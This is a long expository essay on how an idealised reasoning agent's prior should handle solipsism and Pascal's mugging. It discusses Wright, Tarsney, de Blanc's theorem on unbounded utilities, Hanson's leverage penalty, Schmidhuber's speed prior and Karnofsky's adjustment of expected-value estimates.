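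### Assuming the outside world without evidence

The philosopher G. E. Moore claimed to prove that the outside world exists by holding up his hands. Ludwig Wittgenstein responded in notes he wrote at the end of his life, published in 1969 as *On Certainty*. He thought that some propositions, such as that the earth existed long before we were born, differ from those we have checked. He compared them to the hinges that have to stay in place for a door to turn. A historian can use documents to date a battle but not to prove that there was a past, because the documents are evidence about the battle only if there was a past.

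In *Warrant for Nothing (and Foundations for Free)?* (2004), Crispin Wright argued for the related view that you can be entitled to trust a proposition without evidence. Roughly, this requires that your inquiry presupposes the proposition, that you have no sufficient reason to think it false, and that any attempt to justify it would rely on further presuppositions that are no more secure. The proposition that an outside world exists seems to meet these conditions.

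Probability theory supports part of this. Let S be the hypothesis that there is no outside world and that you receive exactly the inputs you have received. S predicts those inputs with certainty, so receiving them can't make it less probable. If S started at one in a million and you gave your inputs a one in a thousand chance, its probability is now one in a thousand. Your inputs can't be your reason for rejecting S, so if you are confident that it is false, that confidence must come from your prior. A Solomonoff prior makes S improbable from the start if the inputs take many bits to specify without a world. The appeal to simplicity therefore doesn't compete with Wright's view, because he could defend the prior as something we are entitled to trust.

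A programmer could build in this trust in several ways, such as giving every solipsistic hypothesis a probability of zero. But then no evidence could ever raise that probability, even if something close to solipsism were true because somebody had connected the agent to a file of random data. The programmer would also need a test for which programs are solipsistic. For example, it isn't clear whether a program contains an outside world if it draws only one room but keeps track of the cup in the cupboard.

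Another way is to give the outside world a high prior probability, which leaves room for correction. The programmer could also add a rule that makes the agent act as if the world exists, whatever probability it assigns. Such a rule is perhaps closest to Wright's account of entitlement as permission to trust a proposition without necessarily believing it.

Critics object that Wright may have shown only that it is sensible to rely on the outside world, not that the outside world is likely to exist. His conditions might also be too permissive, since Jim, the gambler who expects whatever has worked to stop working, could claim that all his inquiries presuppose anti-induction. These objections matter less to a programmer, who already believes in computers and other people, than to a philosopher arguing with a sceptic.

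### When a small credence matters

An agent might also give solipsism a small probability and act as usual. Suppose your credence in solipsism is one in a billion, and you can give one unit of wellbeing either to yourself or to a stranger. If you want to increase total wellbeing, the expected value is 1 if you give it to yourself and 0.999999999 if you give it to the stranger. The difference is too small to matter in almost any decision.

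Christian Tarsney (2021) shows in *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* that this isn't true for every set of values. Average utilitarians judge a world by the average lifetime wellbeing of the people in it. In a world of ten billion people, giving one person a unit of wellbeing raises the average by only 10^-10, but if you are the only person, giving yourself a unit raises it by 1.

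| Who benefits | Gain if others exist | Gain if solipsism is true | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| You | 10^-10 | 1 | 1.1 × 10^-9 |
| A stranger | 10^-10 | 0 | 10^-10 |

Benefiting yourself is therefore about 11 times as good as giving the stranger an equal benefit, even though you are almost certain that the stranger exists.

Tarsney's own example is more extreme because it includes animals and past generations, 10^18 individuals in total. An average utilitarian with the same credence should then care about their own interests a billion times as much as anyone else's. They should take one unit for themselves rather than give a thousand units to each of a thousand others.

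You could avoid this by giving solipsism a much lower probability, but Tarsney thinks that would be overconfident. He suggests leaving at least a 10% chance that our ordinary picture of reality is badly wrong, and at least a tenth of that for alternatives people have already thought of. That leaves at least 1% for those alternatives, and he doubts that thousands or millions of them are as plausible as solipsism. When he informally surveyed 32 people on social media, the median credence among those who gave an exact figure was 1%.

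A Solomonoff-type agent might disagree with Tarsney. With 10^18 individuals, the effect becomes small once the credence in solipsism is well below 10^-18, which takes little more than 60 extra bits of program length. In the earlier example, the list of inputs was 595,000 bits longer than the world program. But a solipsist could accept the world program and claim that only the part that produces their own experience is real. That claim doesn't change the predictions, so it needn't add to the program's length, and simplicity doesn't clearly count against it.

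*Saving Average Utilitarianism from Tarsney* proposes another solution, the self-indication assumption, under which you reason as though you were a random member of the set of all possible people. A world of ten billion people contains ten billion times as many people you could be as a world of one, so you multiply its weight by ten billion. Your credence in solipsism then falls from one in a billion to about one in 10^19. The extra weight on your own interests falls to one part in a billion, the same as for someone who cares about total welfare. The population size cancels out, so the result is the same with 10^18 individuals.

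The assumption has a strange consequence, which Nick Bostrom illustrates with a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists are about to test two equally plausible theories, one of which predicts a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells them the test is unnecessary because, under the assumption, the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely.

A commenter also pointed out that the problem returns unless you are certain of the assumption. If you give it a 99% chance, your credence in solipsism is still about 10^-11. You would then favour yourself by only about 10% among ten billion people, but ten-million-fold among 10^18 individuals.

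Excluding solipsism wouldn't solve the underlying problem. Tarsney imagines an average utilitarian who is 99% sure that the universe will eventually contain 10^50 individuals and thinks there is a 1% chance that it will contain only 10^20. The same benefit raises the average 10^30 times as much in the smaller universe, so it matters about 10^28 times as much there even after weighting by probability. The average utilitarian would therefore base almost every decision on a hypothesis they consider 99% likely to be false, even though neither hypothesis is solipsistic. To fix this, they would have to change their values or how they make decisions under uncertainty.

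### Whether a prior is enough

Konrad was right that an agent can't avoid solipsism without some assumption it hasn't derived, but that assumption can be a suitable prior rather than a separate rule. If a prior favours short programs and doesn't penalize size, an agent that receives enough orderly inputs will usually come to predict them with a model of an outside world.

An agent that cares about other people needs more than a prior, because the prior doesn't determine whether the people in its best model are real. Its designer has to decide how the agent should identify them and whether they count. A rule that solipsism is false wouldn't settle this, because the agent would still have to work out which parts of its model to care about.

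The same prior also assigns some probability to enormous threats. In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, Yudkowsky imagines undetectable demons who will torture 3^^^3 people if you ever say the word "Niblick".

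## Why a simplicity prior leaves an agent open to Pascal's mugging

A prior that favours short programs makes the Niblick demons very improbable, but not nearly improbable enough for an agent that maximizes expected utility to ignore them. Such a prior gives hypotheses with longer descriptions lower probability, but a short description can specify an enormous stake.

### Short descriptions of large numbers

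Suppose the mugger's story takes 1,000 bits to write as a program, including the outside computer, its operator and the threat. Its prior probability is then 2^-1000, or about 10^-301. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky remarks that even a 20-bit penalty seems strict, since it makes a hypothesis a million times less probable.

If the mugger threatened 10^301 people, the expected number of deaths would be about one. But the mugger can easily threaten 3^^4 people instead. That number has about 3.6 trillion digits, and dividing it by 10^301 removes only 301 of them. Changing 3^^4 to 3^^5 might add three bits to the description of the threat, which would divide the probability by eight, but it raises the number of people threatened to 3 to the power of 3^^4.

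In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky imagines a probability that starts with enough zeros after the decimal point to fill a book as long as the Bible. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by this probability still gives, for practical purposes, 3^^^^3.

### A sum that never settles

An agent that considered only this threat would conclude that it should pay. But an expected-utility calculation has to sum over every hypothesis, and that sum may not converge.

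Suppose hypothesis n has a prior of 2^-n, and some act is worth 3^n if hypothesis n is true. Each hypothesis then adds 2^-n × 3^n = 1.5^n to the act's expected utility. The first ten hypotheses have 99.9% of the probability and contribute about 170 to the total. The first twenty contribute about 9,970, and the first hundred more than 10^18. The total grows without limit, and nearly all of it comes from hypotheses that are almost certainly false. If the act were worth only 1.9^n, the total would settle at 19, because the prior would shrink faster than the stakes grew.

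A real computer can consider only finitely many hypotheses before it acts, so it always reaches some total, but its choice may depend on where it stops. Suppose act A is worth 3^n if n is odd and nothing if n is even, and act B is the reverse.

| Hypotheses considered | Total for A | Total for B | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 1.50 | 2.25 | B |
| 3 | 4.88 | 2.25 | A |
| 4 | 4.88 | 7.31 | B |
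| 5 | 12.47 | 7.31 | A |

The agent would keep changing its mind forever, with every hypothesis it considers. Someone could control it just by mentioning a hypothesis it hadn't reached yet.

Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, handles sums like these with the hyperreals, an extension of the ordinary numbers that includes infinite numbers of many sizes. He gives 1+1+1+… the infinite value ω and 2+2+2+… the value 2ω, so an agent could prefer the second.

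However, the result can depend on the order of the sum. The St Petersburg game pays 2^n with probability 2^-n. It is worth ω if you add up its outcomes by the number of coin tosses, but only about the logarithm of ω if you go through the possible payoffs 1, 2, 3 and so on. Some sums, such as 1−2+3−4+…, come out as either positive or negative infinity, depending on an arbitrary choice in how you construct the hyperreals. The difference between acts A and B swings back and forth in the same way, so this choice would also determine which act was better. Even where Ord's method gives a clear ranking, tiny probabilities of vast stakes can decide it.

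### De Blanc's theorem

 

Peter de Blanc, who had discussed a version of the mugging with Yudkowsky in 2006, proved that expected utility fails to converge for every unbounded computable utility function. The problem is therefore not limited to the toy series, where utilities triple while probabilities only halve.

In de Blanc (2007), *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, an agent can feed numbers into an unknown environment, which returns a number for each. The agent has tried some inputs and is considering a new one. Its hypotheses include every computable function that fits the results so far. The theorem needs two conditions:

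- Each of these hypotheses has at least some positive probability that a program can calculate from the hypothesis's code.
- The size of the utility, whether positive or negative, is at least as large as some computable function that has no upper limit.

Under these conditions, the expected utility of the new input doesn't converge. Every unbounded computable utility function meets the second condition, and bounded utilities always give convergent sums. A computable utility function therefore has convergent expected utilities exactly when it is bounded.

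The condition on the prior is weak. The Solomonoff prior meets it, and so would a prior that divided a hypothesis's weight by a trillion for each extra bit of length. Making this penalty steeper doesn't help if a program can calculate it.

The proof relies on a relative of the Busy Beaver function. As Aaronson (2021) explains in *Striking new Beeping Busy Beaver champion*, the nth Busy Beaver number is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols can take, starting from a blank tape, before it halts. These numbers grow faster than any computable function. De Blanc's proof goes roughly as follows:

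1. Number all the programs. Let B(x) be the largest output that any program numbered x or lower gives for the new input, ignoring programs that never finish.
2. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. If it didn't exceed some function f infinitely often, you could add a constant to f and get a computable function F that was always larger than B. You can write a program that uses its own number, so some program p outputs F(p). But B(p) is at least as large as p's output, so F(p) can't be larger than B(p).
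3. Turn each program into a hypothesis that fits all the agent's data and returns, for the new input, a result whose utility is at least as large as the program's output. This conversion is mechanical, so a program can calculate a minimum probability for each hypothesis.
4. Dividing 1 by these minimum probabilities gives numbers that a computable function can keep above. B exceeds that function infinitely often. Each time it does, some hypothesis has a utility larger than 1 divided by its probability, so it adds or subtracts at least 1.

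A sum can't settle if infinitely many of its terms have a size of at least 1.

### Agents that act over time

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that keeps acting and receiving perceptions, and whose utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of perceptions. Suppose that for any number, there is some finite run of perceptions from which a program can confirm that the utility will be at least that large. Then the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If the utility is also unbounded below in the same way, the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

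Experience doesn't solve the problem, because whatever the agent has seen, some computable environment would have produced exactly those perceptions and will now produce an enormous utility. Those perceptions were certain in that environment, so updating on them can't make it less probable.

De Blanc lists four ways out:

- The utility could depend on something other than perceptions. He considers this assumption perhaps the most questionable, because it is like caring about your perceptions of your family instead of your family. Without it the theorem no longer applies, but the sums might still diverge.
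- The utility function could be uncomputable. His example is an agent that values a sequence of perceptions by its Kolmogorov complexity. This has no upper limit, but a short program can't produce a very complex sequence, so the stakes grow slowly. If each program in a numbered list has half the prior of the one before, the expected utility is finite.
- The agent could consider fewer hypotheses, leaving out some computable environments.
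- The utility function could be bounded, which he thinks may be the simplest approach.

AIXI avoids the problem because its discounted rewards have a bounded total. When Wyeth and Hutter generalize AIXI to other utility functions, they require the functions to be continuous, meaning that two histories have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. Every continuous utility function is bounded when there are finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step.

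A bound alone doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists, though. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that can press a button once for a reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the time at which it presses. The reward never exceeds 1, but pressing one step later always earns more, and never pressing earns nothing.

### The mugging without a mugger

None of these results needs a mugger, because the agent's own hypotheses include the vast stakes. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions*, a set of working notes, gives an example for an agent that values happy lives in proportion to their number, even if the lives are identical. One of its hypotheses is a program that does the following:

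1. It reproduces everything the agent has observed so far from a stored list.
2. It picks a number m and computes m^^^m.
3. It simulates a long, happy human life that many times.

The stored list might take billions of bits, but its length doesn't depend on m. If everything except m takes C bits, specifying m takes about log m more, so the prior is roughly 2^(-C)/m. Doubling m only halves the prior, while the number of lives grows by a far larger factor. The sum of the prior times the number of lives over all m therefore diverges, however large C is.

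A few more bits could make the lives in this example depend on whether the agent taps the table. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post observed that "you can pascal-mug yourself" by imagining that your next action determines whether 3^^^^3 people live or die. An agent that searches systematically through hypotheses will find ones like this without anyone suggesting them.

### Bostrom's version

Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* sets up the problem without a Solomonoff prior or up-arrow notation. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a promise of happy days. Pascal values happy days without limit, and the ten livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him. He gives a probability of one in 10 quadrillion that the mugger has magic powers and will use them to keep any promise he makes. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would break even, so the mugger offers 1,000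 quadrillion. Pascal would then give up one happy day for an expected 100.

This stake is 10^18 days, about 200,000 times the age of the universe. It is a 19-digit number, tiny beside 3^^^^3. Bostrom's version therefore shows that the problem can arise for anyone with an unbounded utility function who won't let a probability fall below some minimum.

Pascal's mistake may have been to assign the same probability to every possible promise. Earlier in the dialogue, he thought the mugger much less likely to repay 20,000 livres than 100. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) continues the dialogue, but has Pascal refuse to name a minimum probability. He says that the probability of receiving x days of bliss is 1 in 10^6 × (x + 1,000). The expected value of any single promise is then less than a millionth of a day of bliss.

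The mugger replies that for every possible offer of x days, 2^x colleagues are silently making the same offer. Pascal had guessed that the mugger would offer x days with probability 2^-x, so the number of colleagues cancels this factor. Each possible offer now adds about a millionth of a day to the total, and since there are infinitely many possible offers, the total diverges. Pascal can restore convergence by choosing a function that falls more steeply, but the mugger points out that Pascal's only reason for choosing it is to keep his wallet.

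A Solomonoff-type agent can be mugged without making Pascal's mistake. Its prior depends on how long a promise takes to describe, so it has little reason to consider a promise of 3^^^^3 days much less probable than a promise of a thousand days.

### Whether opposite possibilities cancel

Perhaps the agent can ignore the threat because the opposite is just as likely. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might cause vast suffering in the world outside our simulation, but might equally prevent it. Similarly, the mugger might kill the people only if the agent pays.

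Yudkowsky answered that these are different scenarios, and an agent that calculates their probabilities has no reason to find them exactly equal. Suppose the probability of the deaths is 10^-301 if you refuse, and smaller by one part in 10^100 if you pay. The difference is only 10^-401, but multiplied by 3^^^^3 it still outweighs every other consideration. If the difference instead favours refusing, the agent will keep its five dollars, but it would also sacrifice the Earth to avoid paying, which Yudkowsky called the "same problem".

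Hiller and Hasan defend a more careful version of the cancellation argument. They argue that for every fantastic reward that might follow from paying the mugger, Pascal can find an equally likely and equally large one that might follow from refusing. For example, another stranger might reward him because he refused. The mugger's trick is to draw attention only to the rewards for paying. Hiller and Hasan don't discount small probabilities in general. They still count the small chance that a car journey will worsen climate change, because the journey is more likely to do harm than good.

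They also deny that the mugger's words are evidence for the threat or promise. Someone with unlimited powers would hardly need Pascal's wallet, so asking for it is evidence against having such powers. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that the words do count as evidence, because people keep their word more often than chance would predict.

The argument from symmetry is fairly convincing for a person, who can't calculate these probabilities precisely and may have no reason to favour either side. But a program that does calculate them will usually find some difference, whichever way the mugger's words count as evidence.

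Infinite sums make the pairing harder. Suppose paying and refusing each have possible rewards that contribute 1.5, 2.25, 3.375 and so on. Matching equal terms gives a difference of zero, but matching each term for refusing with the next larger term for paying makes paying infinitely better. A designer could instruct the agent to match equal terms, but that would be another built-in rule rather than a result of the agent's calculations.

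### Whether paying invites more muggers

Another reply is that an agent known to pay will attract more muggers. The commenter who raised this point initially doubted that the resulting harm could outweigh 3^^^^3 lives, but then suggested that false threats might interfere with the agent's response to a real one. Paying could then do as much harm as refusing.

This is a good reason not to pay people who make threats, but the agent would still be basing its decision on a tiny probability of a vast stake. Another commenter made this point about keeping the five dollars in case a more credible mugger comes along, since someone who plans around future muggings hasn't rejected the reasoning behind them.

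The reply also doesn't apply when the agent is alone. If the agent calculates that tapping the table has a tiny chance of saving 3^^^^3 lives, it will tap the table, and doing so won't teach anyone that threats work.

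## Changing the prior to stop the mugging

An agent taps the table to save 3^^^^3 lives because its prior assigns the mugger's story a probability far greater than 1 in 3^^^^3. If the prior assigned such stories a low enough probability, the agent could ignore them and still maximize expected utility. A designer could simply set the probability that low, but three proposals give reasons to think the lower probability is correct. The first lowers the probability of having enormous influence, the second lowers the probability of living in a world that takes a long time to compute, and the third lowers the probability of taking an action of extreme value.

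### The leverage penalty

Robin Hanson suggested the first of these changes in a comment under *Pascal's Mugging*. He proposed that a random person's claims about what they can do should correlate little with whether vast numbers of people get hurt. Yudkowsky restated this as a counting argument. If 3^^^^3 people exist, they can't all have sole control over one another's lives. Nearly all must be among the people affected, so before you know which person you are, your chance of being the one who decides is about 1 in 3^^^^3.

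Yudkowsky later named this the leverage penalty. Combined with the usual penalty for complexity, it gives

prior of a hypothesis = 2^-K × 1/N

Here K is the length of the hypothesis in bits and N is the number of people you could affect if it were true. The expected number of lives at stake is N × 2^-K × 1/N, which is 2^-K. If the mugger's story takes 1,000 bits, paying him saves about 10^-301 lives in expectation, whether he threatens a thousand people or 3^^^^3.

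*Pascal's Muggle* explains why the agent needs both penalties. With the leverage penalty alone, the mugger's offer is worth one life for five dollars, so the agent would still accept it. The sum over all hypotheses also fails to converge, because every hypothesis about saving N lives adds one life to the total. With both penalties, each hypothesis adds only 2^-K, and the total is at most one.

The count also allows for shared responsibility. Suppose at most ten people's decisions lead to any given outcome, and at most ten such decisions largely settle any one person's fate. Then a randomly chosen person has at most a 100/N chance of deciding the fates of N people. This argument would hold even if nobody had ever thought of Pascal's mugging.

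Hanson's counting argument is a better reason for lowering the probability in exact proportion to the stake than the one in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*. That paper argues that if the probability fell faster than the stake grew, an agent might accept 2,000 small offers at a penny each but refuse a single offer of 2,000 times as much for $20. But a proportional penalty has the same effect, because it makes every offer worth the same amount. An agent that values each offer at five cents will pay a penny 2,000 times and still refuse to pay $20 once.

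### What evidence can overcome

With enough evidence, an agent with the leverage penalty can still come to believe that it can affect a great many people. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, so a penalty of 1/N takes about log₂ N bits to overcome. That is about 20 bits for a million lives and 166 bits for 10^50.

Yudkowsky considers a case where the galaxies we can reach could support about 10^80 centuries of life, and the hundred billion or so people who have ever lived on Earth determine whether that happens. The prior probability of being one of those people is around 10^-68, which takes about 226 bits of evidence to overcome. Your eyes send your brain roughly a million bits a second, so if only people on Earth see what you see, a glance around the room gives you enough evidence to overcome that prior.

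The same arithmetic answers an objection in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*. Fixing climate change might affect trillions of future people, so the penalty implies a prior of perhaps one in a trillion that humanity can do anything about it. That prior sounds absurdly pessimistic, but overcoming it takes only 40 bits of evidence, and climate scientists have far more data than that.

No experience could overcome a penalty of 1 in 3^^^^3. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a smaller number, a googolplex, or 10^(10^100). A mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives for five dollars, and when you refuse, he tears open the sky and appears in the gap at a giant keyboard. You would need more than 10^100 bits of evidence to believe his offer. Yudkowsky estimates that a century of sensory experience could never raise the odds of a hypothesis by more than a factor of 10^(10^26), a figure he considers absurdly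 generous. You might come to believe that the mugger runs our universe as a simulation, but you would never believe that he will save a googolplex of people, because it would always be more probable that your neurons had rearranged themselves by chance and produced the scene.

The problem can arise without a mugger. Later in the same story, a physicist finds simple equations for dark energy that fit petabytes of telescope data. The equations also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex of people, provided we don't destroy ourselves first. That would give us far too much leverage, so the agent rejects the equations. This is more worrying than disbelieving the mugger, because the agent is rejecting good physics for a reason unrelated to how well it fits the data.

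### Paying without believing

An agent with a leverage penalty might pay the mugger anyway. Suppose he claims he can save 3^^^3 lives, and then a hole appears in the sky, which is a billion times more likely if he is telling the truth. The probability of his claim rises from 1/3^^^3 to 10^9/3^^^3. Multiplying by the stake gives a billion expected lives, so the agent hands over five dollars even though it is almost certain that this will achieve nothing.

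This calculation leaves out the complexity penalty. If the mugger's story takes 1,000 bits to describe, evidence that favors it by a billion to one supplies only about 30 bits, and the agent will keep its money until it has seen several hundred more bits of evidence. With or without the penalty, the agent's willingness to pay depends on the strength of the evidence, not on the number the mugger names.

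Yudkowsky thought this less stupid than ignoring the sky altogether, but remained suspicious of it. He would conclude that he had got the prior wrong and rethink it. The mugger can reply that seeing the sky open can't favour him by more than 10^(10^26) to 1, so if you would believe him after seeing it, the probability you give his claim now can't be much below 1 in 10^(10^26). Multiplying that by 3^^^3 still gives an enormous number of lives, so, he argues, you should pay at once.

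Yudkowsky accepts that his position is inconsistent, but argues that this is forgivable in an agent with limited computing power. Such an agent doesn't know everything its assumptions imply, much as a mathematician doesn't know every theorem that follows from a set of axioms. If it sees strong evidence for something it thought almost impossible, it can conclude that it misjudged the prior, but it can't conclude this from merely imagining the evidence. Yudkowsky admits that he hasn't fully specified how this would work. To build such an agent, a designer would need a rule for when it should stop updating and reconsider its prior.

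Despite these doubts, he had heard no better reason than Hanson's for thinking that the probability of affecting N people falls at least roughly as fast as 1/N. Unless it does, tiny differences between tiny probabilities will dominate every decision. He also described a reality in which the combined prior would be correct. Every program would exist, with an amount of reality that halves for each extra bit of its length, and everything inside a program would share that program's amount. But he wrote that he was confused about what an "amount of reality" could mean, and he called the overall problem "wide-open".

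### Pigs and infinite populations

Hanson's argument assumes that you could have been one of the people affected. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* replaced the people with 3^^^^^3 pigs on a factory farm outside our universe. If you could never have been a pig, there is no 1/N chance of being the farmer instead, and the penalty disappears. Another commenter replied that Hanson's argument works only if the things that matter to an agent are the same things it counts as what it might have been.

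In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky fixes this by counting causes and effects instead of people. In a finite diagram where each event is a point and arrows run from causes to effects, a randomly chosen point has at most about a 100/N chance of being in a unique position to affect N others. This covers effects on pigs, and also on paperclips if an agent values those. But it penalizes the number of things affected and not their value, so an agent that assigned a utility of 3^^^^3 to a single small event could still be mugged.

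*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* raises another difficulty: in an infinite population, everybody could affect N people. Imagine a family tree in which each person has a thousand children and decides all their fates. If the tree ends, about 99.9% of people are in the last generation and decide nobody's fate. If it never ends, everybody decides the fates of a thousand others, although only one person decides each fate. Yudkowsky restricts his argument to finite cases and suggests that infinity itself may be the problem. But some cosmologists think the universe is infinite, so a designer can't simply assume that it isn't.

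The penalty also requires a change to the Solomonoff prior, which does not account for how many other people a program simulates while producing your observations. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* pointed out that the mugger could promise that his victims will know they are victims. You do not know that you are a victim, so if his story is true, you must be the one who decides. The Solomonoff prior does not reduce the story's probability to reflect this coincidence. To make this reduction, a designer would have to divide each program's weight among the people in it.

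A reply in the same thread noted that this would commit the agent to Brandon Carter's Doomsday Argument, which many philosophers reject. According to the argument, you are unlikely to be among the very first of all the people who will ever live, so there probably won't be vastly more people after you than before you.

### The speed prior

A penalty on computation applies to pigs as well as people. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed one called the speed prior. In *The New AI* (2003), he assumes that some machine is computing everything we observe. Such a machine probably has limited resources, and some things are much harder to compute than others. He therefore suggests that the total probability of all data that no program can produce within t steps should be at most proportional to 1/t.

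Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, study a variant with a simple formula:

S(x) = Σ 2^-ℓ(p) / t(p, x), over the programs p that output x

Here ℓ(p) is the length of the program and t(p, x) is the number of steps the program takes to print x. Doubling the running time lowers a program's weight as much as adding one bit to its length. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps therefore has the same weight as a 30-bit program that runs for one step.

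Simulating 3^^^^3 people takes at least 3^^^^3 steps. If the prior counts all those steps, the mugger's story has a probability below 1 in 3^^^^3 and its expected stake is tiny. But the formula counts only the steps needed to print what the agent has observed. A program could print everything the agent sees up to the moment it refuses to pay, then simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people, and the later steps would not reduce the program's weight. To stop the mugging, a designer would have to make the prior count every step of the computation, including those after the agent's observations.

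The speed prior has advantages for prediction. Filan and colleagues prove that their version learns any sequence that a program can generate in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length. The limit on its errors grows with the logarithm of the length, so it roughly doubles between a thousand bits and a million. The same limit applies to Schmidhuber's original version, though nobody had proved a useful limit for that version on noisy data.

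Unlike the Solomonoff prior, both versions are computable, but neither is practical. Filan and colleagues' method for computing their own version takes roughly 2^(2^n) steps for n bits, ignoring constants, which is already about 10^308 steps for ten bits. They also prove that no polynomial-time program can closely approximate either version. Like Putnam's proof, theirs feeds the approximation whichever bit the approximation assigns the lower probability.

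### Painted skies and lone minds

The speed prior also makes the world we seem to live in less credible, because that world takes so much computation. In 2007, Yudkowsky worried about the painted backdrop and also that an agent might conclude that the universe is a rough simulation of its own mind, which would take exponentially less computation than real quantum physics.

How much the speed prior favors these rivals depends on how much computation the real world needs. If the real world takes 10^100 times as many steps as a faked one, the speed prior lowers its relative probability by a factor of 10^100, or about 332 bits. A program with a painted sky needs extra code to move the stars correctly and match what telescopes show. If this code takes 200 bits, the real sky is 2^200 times as probable under a prior based on length alone, but the painted one is 2^132 times as probable under the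 speed prior.

A program that simulates only your mind needs far more extra code, because it has to contain much of the information in your brain and memories from the start. In a full simulation, the laws of physics eventually produce them. If the extra code takes a billion bits, gaining 332 bits isn't nearly enough to offset it.

The penalty for the real world could be much larger than this, though. On an ordinary computer, the general methods for simulating quantum particles exactly take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of particles. Simulating a thousand particles with two possible states each takes around 2^1000 steps, which is a penalty of 1,000 bits. For the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, the penalty would be around 10^80 bits.

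| Rival to the real world | Extra code it needs | Favoured if the real world loses 332 bits | Favoured if it loses 10^80 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painted sky | 200 bits | Painted sky | Painted sky |
| Lone mind | 1 billion bits | Real world | Lone mind |

A century of sensory experience at a million bits a second comes to about 3 × 10^15 bits, so no lifetime of evidence could make up for a loss of 10^80 bits. An agent with this prior would disbelieve quantum physics as stubbornly as the agent in *Pascal's Muggle* disbelieves the mugger.

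Defenders of the speed prior can accept some of this as a prediction about the world. An article in Serious Science uses the prior to predict that large-scale quantum computation won't work well and that the universe won't get many times older than it is now. The second prediction follows from the 1/t rule, under which a computation that has run for some time has only about a one in ten chance of running ten times as long.

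Schmidhuber describes a short program that runs every possible program and so computes every computable universe. In *In the beginning was the code*, Schmidhuber (2012) says that at any given time, most of the universes computed so far that contain you will come from one of the shortest and fastest programs that compute you. But a program can compute you without computing anybody else. If the fastest way to produce your experiences leaves out other people's, his argument supports solipsism.

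A designer could avoid the exponential slowdown by measuring running time on an idealised quantum computer, which can simulate quantum particles efficiently. The mugger's story would still be extremely improbable. But the real world would still be less probable, by some bits, than a world with a painted sky, and the designer would be choosing the machine to favour the physics we already believe. The speed prior's justification also depends on the claim that a machine with limited resources is computing our world, and we have no direct evidence of such a machine.

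### A prior over the value of actions

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, approached the mugging through the problem of comparing charities. His *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) argues that people should combine a rough estimate of how much good an action will do with a prior based on how much good actions usually do. The rougher the estimate, the more weight the prior should get.

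Websites that rank products do something similar. BeerAdvocate's formula scores every beer as though it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score, which was then 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scores about 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores about 4.70.

For the value of actions, Karnofsky uses a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Suppose your experience suggests that the value of an action has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone estimates that a new action is worth X, and the standard deviation of the error in that estimate is s. If the errors are also normally distributed, the adjusted value is

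X / (1 + s²)

The mugger gives no basis for his number, so the true value could easily be 0 or 2X. Karnofsky therefore sets s equal to X, which makes the adjusted value X / (1 + X²).

| Claimed value X | Adjusted value if the error is always 1 | Adjusted value if the error equals X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.001 |

When the error in the mugger's estimate grows with the size of the promise, bigger promises are worth less. This adjustment is much larger than the one people usually make. Someone who thinks the estimate is 99.99% likely to be worthless still values a promise of X at 0.0001X, which grows without limit as the mugger raises X.

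The result depends on how quickly the bell curve falls. Under a normal prior, the chance that an action is worth at least 10 is about 10^-23, and the chance that it is worth at least 100 is about 10^-2174. If the chance of a value of at least X were instead 1/X, values between 1 and 10 would add about 2.3 to an action's expected value, values between 10 and 100 would add another 2.3, and so on for each further factor of ten. The expected value would then be infinite even without the mugger's claim.

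The total is still infinite even if you are fairly sure that the bell curve is right. If you give the bell curve a probability of 99.99% and the heavier-tailed distribution 0.01%, each range still adds about 0.00023 to the total.

Toby Ord made a related objection in the comments. He agreed that people should adjust rough estimates towards a prior, but said that in the mugger's case the right distribution is neither normal nor log-normal. (In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, which allows values to differ by many orders of magnitude.) Karnofsky replied that a log-normal distribution was a more reasonable approximation than Ord seemed to think, and that most of his own arguments didn't depend on it.

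That may be true of his arguments about charities, but his answer to the mugger depends on a thin tail. A Solomonoff-type agent has an extremely heavy tail, because a 1,000-bit story about 3^^^^3 lives still has a probability of about 10^-301. Such an agent calculates the value of an action from the probabilities it assigns to different worlds. If a designer gave it a separate bell curve for the value of its actions, the curve would conflict with those probabilities unless the designer changed them too.

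Karnofsky was also advising people, who can draw on experience and intuition. He wrote that he couldn't usefully state his own prior for charities and that trying to write it down could make it much less accurate, but a programmer has to write down an agent's prior.

### Which changes make solipsism likelier

Hanson's penalty and Karnofsky's prior both lower the probability of worlds in which an agent's actions matter a great deal. This can favor solipsism, because in a solipsistic world the agent's actions affect nobody else. But unlike the speed prior, neither lowers the probability of a world for being large or hard to compute, so neither gives the agent a reason to doubt the existence of galaxies it can never affect.

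The leverage penalty makes little difference for an ordinary life. If you can affect 10,000 people, solipsism gains about 13 bits, but in the earlier camera example the outside world was ahead by 595,000 bits.

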